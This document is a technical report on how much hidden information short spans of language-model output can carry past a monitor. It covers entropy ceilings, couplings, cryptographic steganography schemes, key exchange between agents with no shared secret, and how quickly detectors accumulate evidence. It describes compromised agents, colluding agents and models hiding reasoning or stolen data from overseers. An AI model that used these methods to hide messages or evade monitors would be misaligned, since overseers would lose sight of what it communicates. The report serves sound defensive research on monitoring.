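# How much hidden information short pieces of AI output can carry undetected

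## The problem and the quantities needed to state it

Steganography hides one message inside another so that an onlooker doesn't suspect it is there. Encryption scrambles a message but doesn't conceal that the message exists. People have practised steganography since antiquity, using methods such as invisible ink, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, give it a new medium. These models choose their words partly at random, and other programs now read much of what they write. A model, or someone who has taken control of one, could use that randomness to hide a plan or a stolen password in ordinary prose for another program or person to recover. How serious the threat is depends on how much information a short piece of output can hide and how much evidence of hiding it gives an inspector.

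### The prisoners' problem

The standard setting dates from 1983, when Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described two accomplices in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads every one, and will stop the plan if anything looks like code, so they have to hide the plan in letters that seem innocent. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) recounts that the story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were to transmit some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location, and each side had to work out what information the other's equipment could send undetected.

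The problem involves a sender, a receiver and a monitor who reads everything that passes between them. The hidden message is the payload, and its size is measured in bits. A span is a short piece of output that the monitor examines as a unit, such as a sentence, a segment of a URL or one step of reasoning. The cover distribution gives the probability that an honest system would produce each possible output. The monitor would like to know this distribution, because departures from it can reveal a payload. The sender and receiver would like to share a key, secret information that the monitor lacks. Anderson and Petitcolas follow the usual convention of cryptography and assume that the monitor knows the hiding method, so secrecy depends entirely on the key.

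In AI systems, who acts as sender, receiver and monitor varies from case to case. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) describes reading that text as an imperfect chance to check a model's intentions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common practice for another language model to act as the monitor, reviewing an agent's actions, its reasoning, or both. The sender and receiver are here the same model at different points in its reasoning, since an early step can leave something for a later step to use. Monitoring is difficult because nobody has the cover distribution. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that collecting one is circular,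 because assembling a set of honest traces requires already being able to tell which traces are honest. Normal reasoning also differs a good deal between models, so a baseline from one may not fit another.

Messages between two agents resemble the prison example more closely. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) imagine a personal assistant on someone's device that can open private health records and hands a routine task to an agent in the cloud. If an attacker has tampered with the assistant, its phrasing could depend on whether a record contains a particular diagnosis. The cloud agent would then learn one private fact while completing the task as usual. A monitor at the edge of the device can read each message but not the record that influenced its phrasing.

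A URL can also carry information to whoever runs a website, because sites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, whatever page comes back. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes attackers who plant instructions in web content to make an agent request an address containing private data, perhaps while loading an image in the background. The agent then sends the data without having planned to. In OpenAI's example, the data is visible as a labelled value at the end of the address. A monitor would have more trouble detecting data in an address that looks like any other.

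### Why a model's output has room for a payload

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, divide the process into two steps. The model first gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

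The number *T*, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability spreads. As *T* approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes all of it.

The second step is to draw a token at random according to these probabilities. One common method lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picks a random point on the line and takes the token whose stretch contains that point. Suppose the next word is "quickly" with probability 0.5, "soon" with 0.3 and "promptly" with 0.2. A random number of 0.62 falls in the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8, so the model writes "soon". The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should produce the same text again, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding errors in the hardware.

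A monitor who sees only the word "soon" cannot tell whether the point on the line was chosen at random or to encode a payload. All three words were plausible, so a sender who steers among them writes nothing odd. Careless steering would make some words too frequent over time, but careful steering can leave every probability exactly as it was. The hiding is then perfectly undetectable, meaning that no test on the output alone beats chance.

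Entropy measures how much freedom of this kind a distribution contains. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, introduce it through surprise. An outcome of probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits, which is zero for a certainty and grows as the outcome becomes rarer. Entropy is the average surprise:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so one toss can convey the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no answers to identify one of them. Uneven odds lower the entropy. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. A four-way choice in which one option has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has only 0.24 bits, much less than the fair coin, even though it has more options.

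Temperature therefore changes how much hidden information each token can carry. If a model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 1, the odds at temperature 1 are about 73 to 27 and the entropy is 0.84 bits. At temperature 0.5, the odds are about 88 to 12 and the entropy is 0.53 bits. At temperature zero, the model always picks the higher-scoring token, so the entropy is zero. Over a sentence, twenty independent choices of half a bit each add up to 10 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 messages.

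Rinberg and colleagues rely on a basic theorem that a hiding scheme cannot transmit more information than the entropy of its output. This gives the monitor an upper bound on the hidden information, but Anderson and Petitcolas warned that such bounds do not show how much a sender can hide safely.

### What fits, what shows and what arrives

People often confuse three separate questions: how many bits a span can hold, whether a monitor can detect them, and whether the receiver can recover them. A web address ending in a long string of random characters can hold a 128-bit secret that the receiver will read without error, but a monitor may well notice the string at once. A single bit encoded in the choice between two synonyms may go undetected, but it may also be lost if a program rewords the sentence before it reaches the receiver.

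Older work on covert channels, which are communication paths that a system's designers did not intend, already treated capacity and detectability as separate questions. *An Insight to Covert Channels*, a 2013 overview, lists capacity, stealth and robustness as its criteria, where robustness is a channel's resistance to noise and to attempts to shut it down. Simmons's follow-up to the prisoners' problem, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, makes the same distinction. In it, a message carries *r* extra bits that prove who sent it, and the sender can divert a smaller number *l* of them to a payload without changing the open message. This reduces protection against forgery to *r* − *l* bits. If 8 of 20 bits go to the payload, a forger's chance of success rises from about one in a million to about one in 4,000. A separate result is that, under reasonable conditions, detecting the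 channel is as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

A monitor that flags every message catches every payload, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

The usual measure of how much information reaches the receiver is mutual information, the number of bits by which the receiver's reading reduces uncertainty about what the sender sent. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines the sender's goal using this measure. The transmission must escape detection, and the mutual information between the payload and the receiver's estimate of it must be above zero. A receiver who guesses a random bit correctly half the time has learned nothing. One who is right 75 percent of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions, gets only 0.19 bits per attempt.

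*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) criticises the common shortcut of computing a channel's leak from the receiver's accuracy alone, which can mislead anyone testing whether a defence has closed the channel. In a finite test, a receiver who is purely guessing will rarely score exactly 50 percent. If 520 of 1,000 guesses are correct, the shortcut gives a leak of about a thousandth of a bit per guess, even though the channel carries nothing. The remedy is to estimate mutual information from the full table of bits sent against bits received, with a correction for sample size. The shortcut's error is tiny per message, but it matters when someone multiplies it by a very large number of messages or wants to certify that a leak is exactly zero.

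### How large a payload has to be

Payloads worth hiding differ in size by a factor of trillions. The table compares four of them at two hiding rates, which are illustrative, not measured.

| Payload | Size in bits | Spans needed at 10 bits each | Spans needed at 0.1 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal to "defect now" | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| A choice of one target among four | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| A cryptographic key | 128 | 13 | 1,280 |
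| The weights of a one-terabyte model | about 8 trillion | 800 billion | 80 trillion |

The weights of a model are the numbers fixed by training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the server running the model, and they count the size of the weights among the defender's advantages. Stealing the weights quickly moves a conspicuous amount of data, and stealing them slowly enough to escape notice may take so long that the model has lost its value by the end. More traffic also helps the monitor learn what output looks like when it hides nothing. Anderson and Petitcolas observed that the rate at which an attacker can safely hide bits shrinks as the monitor sees more text, and might even tend to zero. For theft of the weights, the rate an attacker can sustain across billions of spans therefore matters far more than whether one sentence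 can hide 5 bits or 10.

A single span may hold an entire payload of one or two bits, so the monitor has to decide on the evidence of that span or not at all. A cryptographic key takes about a dozen sentences or well over a thousand, depending on the rate. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that their detector missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token over 250 responses. They concluded that holding leaks to such rates could slow the theft of weights enough but would not protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 128-bit key needs about 4,300 tokens, while a terabyte of weights needs some 270 trillion.

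Moskowitz and Kang made the general point three decades earlier, about military computer systems. Engineers rated a covert channel by its Shannon capacity, the rate it can sustain in the long run. (In this report, the capacity of a single span is the most payload it can carry under a stated limit on detectability.) Moskowitz and Kang gave the counterexample of a channel that takes 1 tick to send the first bit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, and twice as long for each bit after that. Its long-run rate is zero, yet it delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. They proposed a "small message criterion", under which a system's owners state how long a message they will tolerate leaking, in how much time and with what fidelity.

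Leaking fewer bits does not necessarily cause less harm, either. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that people who expect a small leak to do little damage usually assume the sender does not care which bits get out. An ordinary program has no reason to prefer the most damaging fact in a file to an arbitrary fragment. A capable agent might, and it could use its one bit to reveal whether a customer is likely to default on a loan. The receiver must know which question the bit answers, and Schroeder de Witt thinks shared background knowledge can tell the receiver this without any message. The argument is theoretical and depends on how well two models can converge on the same question unprompted. If they cannot, they need an earlier agreement, which must also pass the monitor or predate it. The argument also loses its force when the harm is spread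 over many bits of a record, because limiting capacity then limits the damage.

### Monitors that read and monitors that intervene

Simmons's warden can be passive, reading the traffic and raising an alarm, or active, changing or restricting what gets through whether or not it has found anything. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a wartime-style postal censor who changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The change preserved the open meaning but spoiled the payload, and the reply revealed the hidden channel. Motwani and colleagues apply the distinction to AI agents. A passive monitor may see only the agents' messages or also their internal states, and an active one may insert messages or alter those states.

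OpenAI's protection for links is an active monitor that restricts which addresses an agent may fetch automatically. An independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, must have already seen the exact address on the public web. Otherwise the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user first. The check does not have to recognise a payload, because an address made up to carry someone's data is unlikely to be in the crawler's index. Some entropy remains, since the agent still chooses which public page to request. Pandey and colleagues study a similar restriction for messages between agents, which reduces each message to a standard form containing only what the task requires. If the task is to choose one of 16 routes, such a message can carry at most 4 bits, and the agent also needs those bits to give the honest answer.

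Intervention hinders work even when nobody is hiding anything. Moskowitz and Kang analyzed a database in which every user must approve each update, and a privileged user can leak bits by approving or refusing. Random refusals mask the leak but also delay legitimate updates. If 15 users each refuse one time in ten, an update needs nearly five attempts on average. Similarly, a monitor that rewrites prose to disrupt hidden messages may also change wording that the task needed. A passive monitor leaves the output unchanged, but it can detect only what is detectable from the output's statistics.

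## Proofs about capacity: how much can be hidden without a statistical trace

A monitor that relies on statistics can succeed only if output with a payload differs in some way from output without one. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned this into a definition. The monitor has to decide between two hypotheses. Either the span came from an honest system, with cover distribution *P*, or it came from a sender who is hiding something and whose outputs follow another distribution, *Q*. Cachin measured the gap between the two by their relative entropy:

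*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)]

The sum runs over every possible output *x* and gives more weight to outputs that an honest system produces often. Quanta Magazine compares relative entropy to an abstract kind of distance, although swapping *P* and *Q* usually changes its value. Relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Cachin calls hiding perfectly secure in that case, which is what "perfectly undetectable" means here.

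In the earlier choice among "quickly", "soon" and "promptly", the probabilities without a hidden message are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If an imprecise hiding method changes the last two to 0.25 each, the relative entropy between the two distributions is about 0.015 bits per word.

### Why entropy is the ceiling

A payload cannot exceed the entropy of the output that carries it, as noted earlier, and perfect undetectability ties this limit to the entropy of honest output. Write *M* for the payload, *S* for the output that carries it and *C* for honest output. The information that *S* gives about *M* is

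*I*(*M*;*S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*M*) ≤ *H*(*S*) = *H*(*C*)

Here *H*(*S*|*M*) is the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows the payload. It cannot be negative, which gives the inequality. The last equality holds because *S* and *C* have the same distribution. The argument also works when the receiver has a key, because knowing the key cannot raise the average uncertainty about the output.

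Only that last step depends on undetectability. A sender who has to match the cover distribution is limited to the entropy an honest system's output would have had, but one who doesn't mind being caught can exceed that limit by writing stranger output.

A fully determined span therefore can't carry hidden information undetected. If an agent's task is to copy an order number into a tool argument, every honest agent writes the same digits, so the entropy is zero. A different number could convey something, but no honest agent would have written it. The monitor also has to count everything else the receiver can observe. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, includes the time of each transmission in its definition of a channel, because two people could communicate through the timing of their emails without changing the text. An agent could likewise convey information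 by sending the correct order number early or late.

### What one span can carry

A single span often carries less than its entropy because the payload may not fit evenly into the available choices. The tool for working out the fit is a coupling, a joint distribution of two random quantities whose separate distributions are fixed. Here it gives the probability of each pairing of payload and output, and its totals must match both the payload's distribution and the cover distribution. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) proves that an encoding method is perfectly secure if and only if a coupling induces it.

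Suppose that the payload is a fair bit and that an honest system writes message A with probability 2/3 and message B with probability 1/3. One possible coupling makes the two independent. The monitor sees nothing unusual, and the receiver learns nothing. The following coupling does much better:

| | Message A | Message B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bit is 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
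| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

When the bit is 0, the sender always writes A. When it is 1, the sender writes B two times in three and A otherwise. The bottom row matches the honest probabilities exactly, so the monitor gains nothing from reading the message. A receiver who sees B knows that the bit is 1, and a receiver who sees A and guesses 0 is right three times in four.

The information that gets through is the entropy of the bit plus the entropy of the message, minus the entropy of the pair:

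*I* = 1 + 0.918 − 1.459 = 0.459 bits

The first two terms are fixed, so the sender does best by making the third as small as possible. A coupling that does this is called a minimum-entropy coupling. Pandey and colleagues give a limit of 0.459 bits for this example, exactly half the message's entropy.

The loss comes from probabilities that don't divide evenly. In the earlier example, "quickly" has probability 0.5 and the other two words share the rest. A sender could write "quickly" for 0 and choose between "soon" and "promptly" in their usual proportions for 1, which conveys a full bit without changing any probability. A fair bit fits perfectly whenever the possible outputs can be divided into two groups that each have a total probability of one half. Deciding whether such a division exists is the partition problem, a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve in general.

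Finding a minimum-entropy coupling is hard for similar reasons, so a monitor with a large set of possible outputs may be unable to compute the exact limit. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) reports that the best known algorithms come within 1 bit of the optimum, but that margin is too wide to be much help when a whole span carries half a bit. *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) has since studied approximations with an adjustable margin of error, ε. Entropy is the safer figure for a monitor to use because it is much easier to compute and never understates how much a perfectly undetectable sender can hide.

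### Why several spans carry more than the sum of their limits

Suppose the sender hides two fair bits in two independent messages, each with the same probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Pandey and colleagues show that the limit for the pair is higher than 0.918 bits, which is twice the limit for one message, and that it depends on when the sender learns the second bit.

| Arrangement | Most payload, in bits | Share of the messages' entropy |
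|---|---|---|
| One message, one bit | 0.459 | 50% |
| Two messages, each handled separately | 0.918 | 50% |
| Two messages, second bit unknown when the first goes out | 1.099 | 60% |
| Two messages, both bits known in advance | 1.394 | 76% |

The third row exceeds the second because the second message can resolve uncertainty left by the first. If the first message was B, the receiver already knows the first bit, and the second message adds 0.459 bits as before. If the first message was A, the receiver is still unsure about both bits. The four possible pairs then have probabilities of 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, which can be split into groups closer to 2/3 and 1/3, so the second message can convey 0.730 bits. Since the first message is A two-thirds of the time, the second carries 0.639 bits on average, and the total is 1.099.

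A sender who knows both bits from the start can treat the two messages as one larger choice. The pair AA has probability 4/9, AB and BA have 2/9 each, and BB has 1/9. With four outcomes, the sender has more ways to match the four equally likely payloads and wastes less capacity. A stolen password is this kind of payload, because the sender has all of it before writing anything. An agent that signals something about each new record as it arrives wastes more capacity, because it does not know the later bits in advance.

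Longer payloads reduce the waste further. A sender with a 128-bit cryptographic key can divide the key's possible values into groups very close to 2/3 and 1/3 of the total, so even the first message can carry nearly all of its 0.918 bits. About 140 such messages could carry the whole key. A monitor that assumed 0.459 bits per message would expect the sender to need about 280.

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes a method of this type for language models, called iMEC, which Schroeder de Witt and others published in 2023. The receiver works out a fixed-length payload gradually, token by token. The method preserves the model's probabilities exactly, but the receiver sometimes gets bits wrong, and the computation is slow when the vocabulary is large. These engineering problems give a monitor no statistical evidence.

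*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves a general version of the result. For sources with limited memory, the hidden bits per output approach the source's entropy as the sender works with longer blocks. Limits for single spans can therefore badly understate how much a long exchange can carry, but the total entropy of the exchange is still an upper bound.

To be perfectly undetectable, a sender who works across spans also has to match the distribution of the entire transcript, not just of each span. Pandey and colleagues compare an honest system that writes two independent fair bits with a sender whose two bits always agree. Each of the sender's bits looks fair by itself, but a monitor that looks at both sees them agree every time, while the honest system's bits agree only half the time.

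### Capacity against a particular detector

A real monitor may use a much weaker test than a comparison with the full cover distribution. In *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) define capacity for a given detector. A rate is securely achievable if the receiver's probability of error and the detector's probability of raising an alarm can both fall to zero as the output grows longer. The capacity is the upper limit of such rates. A more general version requires only that the two probabilities stay below chosen limits, ε for errors and δ for alarms.

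Harmsen and Pearlman illustrate this with a detector that reads strings of zeros and ones and raises an alarm when more than half the digits are ones. It passes only one string of length 1, so a single digit can't carry any hidden information. It passes 4 of the 8 strings of length 3, enough for 2 bits, and 11 of the 16 strings of length 4, enough for about 3.5 bits. For long strings, the sender can approach one bit per digit, even if an honest system writes a zero nine times in ten, with an entropy of only 0.47 bits per digit. The sender can exceed the entropy ceiling because the detector checks only whether ones outnumber zeros and ignores most of the evidence.

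Many practical detectors, which Harmsen and Pearlman call memoryless, examine each item separately and raise an alarm if any one looks suspicious. A sender can get past such a detector with any sequence of individually acceptable items, even if the whole sequence would never occur in honest output. Any stated capacity should therefore be accompanied by the test the sender has to pass.

### Hiding that no feasible computation can find

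Perfect undetectability requires the sender and receiver to share a long secret key. In the coupling above, the sender writes B two-thirds of the time when the bit is 1. If nine in ten payload bits are 1, B will appear in 60 percent of messages instead of the expected 33 percent. The usual remedy is to combine each payload bit with a secret random bit so that the result looks like a fair coin toss. Each secret bit can be used only once, so the key must be as long as the payload.

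A fresh key can also raise the capacity of a single message. Suppose the sender and receiver share random numbers that mark a third of their messages to be ignored. The sender always writes A in those messages and uses the payload bit to choose between A and B in the rest. A still appears 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 of the time, but the receiver gains two-thirds of a bit per message on average. The limit of 0.459 bits applies when the receiver has no such key.

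In 2002, Hopper and colleagues replaced the long key with a short one by weakening the guarantee. In their test, the monitor can draw any number of honest outputs. It then gets access to an unknown system, which either hides payloads that the monitor chooses or writes honest output of the same length. The monitor's advantage is the difference between its probabilities of answering "hidden payload" in the two cases. Perfect undetectability requires this advantage to be zero, while computational undetectability only requires it to be negligible for any monitor with a realistic amount of computing time. Negligible means that, as the key gets longer, the advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length.

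Their proof uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed calculation whose results look random to anyone without the key. The sender chooses among ordinary outputs of the honest system, and the key determines which payload bit each output represents. If the function were truly random, the chosen outputs would have exactly the same distribution as honest output. A monitor that could tell the two apart could therefore tell the function from a random one, and cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can. Hopper and colleagues also show that secure hiding of this kind is possible if and only if one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already assumes that they exist.

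The guarantee covers only monitors that read messages without changing them. Hopper and colleagues prove that some hidden messages can also survive a monitor that makes changes, as long as those changes are restricted. A monitor free to replace every message with a newly sampled one that contains no hidden information would destroy any payload.

Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, applies the computational guarantee to chatbots. He had worked with Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn to design a watermark that marks text as machine-written, and he extends it here to hide an arbitrary payload. The receiver needs the key to recover the payload, but not the prompt that produced the response. The payload can grow in proportion to the length of the response, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

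In one demonstration, Meta's language model Llama 2 wrote an email asking a professor for an easier exam, and about 150 words of it carried the initials "OZ", encoded in 10 bits. Zamir also ran the method with GPT-2, an older model, 100 times at each of several response lengths and found that the payload grew roughly in proportion to length. Both demonstrations used a simpler version of the method, and the proof for that version covers only one response per key. The method is vulnerable to editing, and Zamir expects a complete rephrasing to remove the payload.

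### Why short and predictable spans are difficult

Entropy is an average, so it can be high even when one output is very common. Hopper and colleagues therefore use min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely output. If that output has probability *p*, the min-entropy is −log₂ *p*. Their theorem requires more than 1 bit of min-entropy for each block of output, so every possible block must have a probability below one half.

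The two-way message above fails this test, since A has probability 2/3 and the min-entropy is 0.585 bits. Two messages together pass, because the most likely pair has probability 4/9. The sender has to combine more pieces when the text is more predictable. For example, if the most likely wording of each reasoning step has probability 0.95 and the steps are independent, it takes 14 steps to exceed 1 bit.

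Even at that threshold, the method is unreliable. Suppose a block has only two possible values, each with probability one half. The keyed function assigns a payload bit to each value, and half the time it assigns the same bit to both. In those cases the sender can't choose which bit the block carries, and it is wrong half the time. About one payload bit in four therefore arrives wrong, and Hopper and colleagues estimate that correcting the errors roughly doubles the number of blocks needed.

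Zamir's method needs more entropy because it protects the sender against a monitor that can send many prompts. If the key alone determined every random choice, the same prompt would always produce the same response, and a monitor could expose the method by sending a prompt twice. Each response therefore starts with random choices that don't depend on the key, which make the rest of the response unique. This opening must contain roughly as many bits of entropy as the key has, and the payload comes after it. With a 128-bit key and half a bit of entropy per token, the opening would take about 256 tokens. The method then uses a similar amount of entropy to help the receiver find where the opening ended.

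A short response cannot provide such an opening. If a prompt has 1,024 equally likely answers, about 38 requests will more likely than not produce a repeated answer. Zamir cites a proof from the earlier watermarking paper that some such condition is necessary for outputs to remain undetectable under repeated questioning.

This proof gives only limited reassurance to someone monitoring single sentences or tool arguments, because it assumes that the sender reuses a key and that the monitor can repeat its questions. A sender with fresh secret bits can hide part of a bit in one two-way choice, as the coupling showed, and the first method of Hopper and colleagues avoids reuse because the sender and receiver keep a shared counter. Many monitors also see each message only once. Low entropy limits how much a short span can carry in all these cases, but a small payload may still be undetectable.

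### Agents that start without a shared key

Most of these results assume that the sender and receiver agreed on a key beforehand, which might seem unlikely for two agents from different companies. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University remove this assumption in *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange*, which is listed in the *Accepted Papers* (2026) of FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. They prove that two agents with no prior key can hold a hidden conversation inside an ordinary one, even if the entropy of each message stays constant as the desired level of security increases. Earlier methods without a shared key needed more entropy per message as security increased.

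The title refers to key exchange, a standard technique that lets two parties establish a shared secret while an eavesdropper reads everything they send. The guarantee is computational, so it depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. The agents also need enough messages with some freedom of choice. Both must know and follow the same procedure, which need not be secret, and each must control its own random choices.

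Keeping agents from sharing secrets before they meet does not ensure that their conversation is free of hidden messages, and under the theorem's assumptions, no practical test of the transcript alone can determine whether it is. The theorem is much less worrying for a single short message, because agents without a shared secret must first establish a key. In the elliptic-curve key exchange that secures many websites, each side sends about 256 bits. At one hidden bit per message, each agent would need to send about 256 messages before the hidden conversation began, and a method that tolerates errors would probably require more. Restricting agents to short exchanges, or to messages with almost no free choice, could therefore prevent them from establishing a key.

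### Whether the sender knows the cover distribution

A hidden message is perfectly undetectable only if the sender exactly reproduces the probabilities of ordinary text. This is unrealistic for human writing, because nobody can list the probabilities of everything a person might say next. A program that runs a language model can read those probabilities directly from the model. Scientific American reported that security might be impossible to guarantee for human-written text, but that a new proof showed how to achieve it for machine-generated text.

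Some methods need less knowledge of the source. When successive outputs are independent and follow the same distribution, "ab" and "ba" are equally likely, so a sender can hide a bit in their order without knowing the probability of "a" or "b". Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, prove that perfectly undetectable hiding can maintain a positive rate under these conditions. The few earlier methods they knew of had rates that shrank towards zero. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* extends the idea to sources in which each output depends only on a fixed number of previous ones, and the sender needs to know only an upper limit on that number. It also shows that hiding runs into computational limits if the sender can assume nothing about the source. Language fits these conditions poorly, since a word may depend on something thousands of tokens earlier.

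Hopper and colleagues require only that the sender can sample from the honest system, but they warn that their proofs assume perfect sampling. The sender must be able to return to the same point in a conversation and draw again independently. A person cannot do this reliably, and they expected a real monitor to exploit this. A program with its own copy of a language model can do it easily by rerunning the model from the same text.

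The copy still has to match the system the monitor treats as honest. A different temperature, a hidden instruction or a later version of the model would change the probabilities. Suppose the sender believes message A has probability 0.7 when the true figure is 2/3. The relative entropy is about 0.004 bits per message, which is far too little to notice in one message but adds up to 3.7 bits over a thousand independent messages. Such errors lead to the square-root law, under which the payload a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the amount of output.

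The assumption is most doubtful when the model itself is the sender. The proofs assume that the sender controls the random draw that selects each token, but a model controls only the scores that go into the draw. It would have to change those scores to suit the payload while keeping its choices, averaged over all possible payloads, the same as its honest behaviour. That requires accurate knowledge of how it would otherwise have written, and none of these proofs shows that a trained model has it. A monitor with access to the model's internal calculations could also see the altered scores, even if the finished text showed no trace of them.

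## Proofs about detection: how much evidence a short span gives

A sender who gets the cover distribution slightly wrong leaves a statistical trace, but it may be too faint for a monitor to act on. The monitor has to decide whether the output came from the cover distribution *P* or the sender's distribution *Q*, which statisticians call a hypothesis test. It can err by accusing an honest system (a false alarm) or by letting a payload through (a miss).

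### What one span can reveal

Any test of a single span, however complicated, comes down to a list *A* of outputs that set off the alarm. The false alarm rate is *P*(*A*), the total probability of those outputs in an honest system, and the detection rate is *Q*(*A*). The total variation distance *V* is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any such list. It follows at once that

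detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + *V*

A monitor that flagged 1 percent of spans at random would catch 1 percent of payloads, so reading the spans can add at most *V* to the catch rate. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, state the same limit in terms of errors: the false alarm and miss rates of the best test add up to 1 − *V*. Anwar and colleagues calculate that the best possible accuracy is (1 + *V*)/2 when honest and payload-bearing spans are equally common.

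In the earlier three-word example, the imprecise sender writes "promptly" with probability 0.25 instead of 0.2 and writes "soon" less often to compensate, so the best list contains only "promptly". A monitor using this list flags 25 percent of the sender's words and 20 percent of honest ones. The distance *V* is therefore 0.05, and the best accuracy is 52.5 percent, slightly above the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

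Calculating *V* for a whole sentence would mean adding up differences over every sentence the system might write. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper limit from the relative entropy *D*, which is usually easier to work out:

*V* ≤ √(*D*/2)

Here *D* is in nats, which use natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The relative entropy in the three-word example is 0.015 bits, or about 0.01 nats, so *V* is at most √0.005, or 0.071. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, no monitor can catch more than 8.1 percent of spans with this relative entropy.

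The true figure is lower still. Filler's doctoral dissertation on hiding data in images uses a sharper inequality from Cachin's work, in which α is the false alarm rate and β the miss rate:

α ln[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/β] ≤ *D*

With α and *D* both at 0.01, the detection rate cannot exceed 3.1 percent. A monitor with no false alarms must miss at least a fraction e^(−*D*) of payloads, so at this *D* it catches at most 1 percent. In the three-word example, detection stays below the 3.1 percent limit because a sender is only 1.25 times as likely as an honest system to write "promptly". A monitor limited to 1 percent false alarms must ignore most occurrences of the word, and it catches 1.25 percent of the sender's words.

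### How evidence accumulates

With many spans, the best test adds up the evidence from each. For every span *x*, the monitor calculates ln[*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)], which is positive if a sender is more likely than an honest system to write *x* and negative if less likely. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other test with the same false alarm rate detects senders more often.

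In the three-word example, each "promptly" adds 0.22 to the total, each "soon" subtracts 0.18 and "quickly" changes nothing. On average, the total rises by about 0.01 nats per word if a sender is hiding information and falls by about 0.01 if the system is honest. This average rate is the relative entropy, so relative entropy determines how fast evidence builds up. When spans are independent, their relative entropies add.

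At a fixed miss rate, the false alarm rate of the best test falls roughly as e^(−*nD*) over *n* spans. If *D* is 0.01, the monitor needs about ln 100 / 0.01, or 460, spans to bring the false alarm rate down to 1 percent. By this standard estimate, a trace that is barely detectable in one span becomes reliably detectable within a few hundred.

The estimate is somewhat optimistic. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) point out in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that formulas of this kind describe what happens as the number of samples grows without limit and guarantee nothing for a finite number. In the three-word example, a bell-curve approximation of the total implies that a monitor with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would catch the sender about 77 percent of the time after 460 words. It would need about 1,070 words to reduce both false alarms and misses to 1 percent.

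A guarantee for finite numbers comes from Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*. The divergence in the title, *d*, is a symmetric version of relative entropy that compares each distribution with the average of the two. With *d* in bits, the summed test has an average error of at most ε once

*n* ≥ ln(1/ε) / (*d* ln 2)

For the three-word example *d* is about 0.0036 bits, so about 1,800 words guarantee an average error of 1 percent or less.

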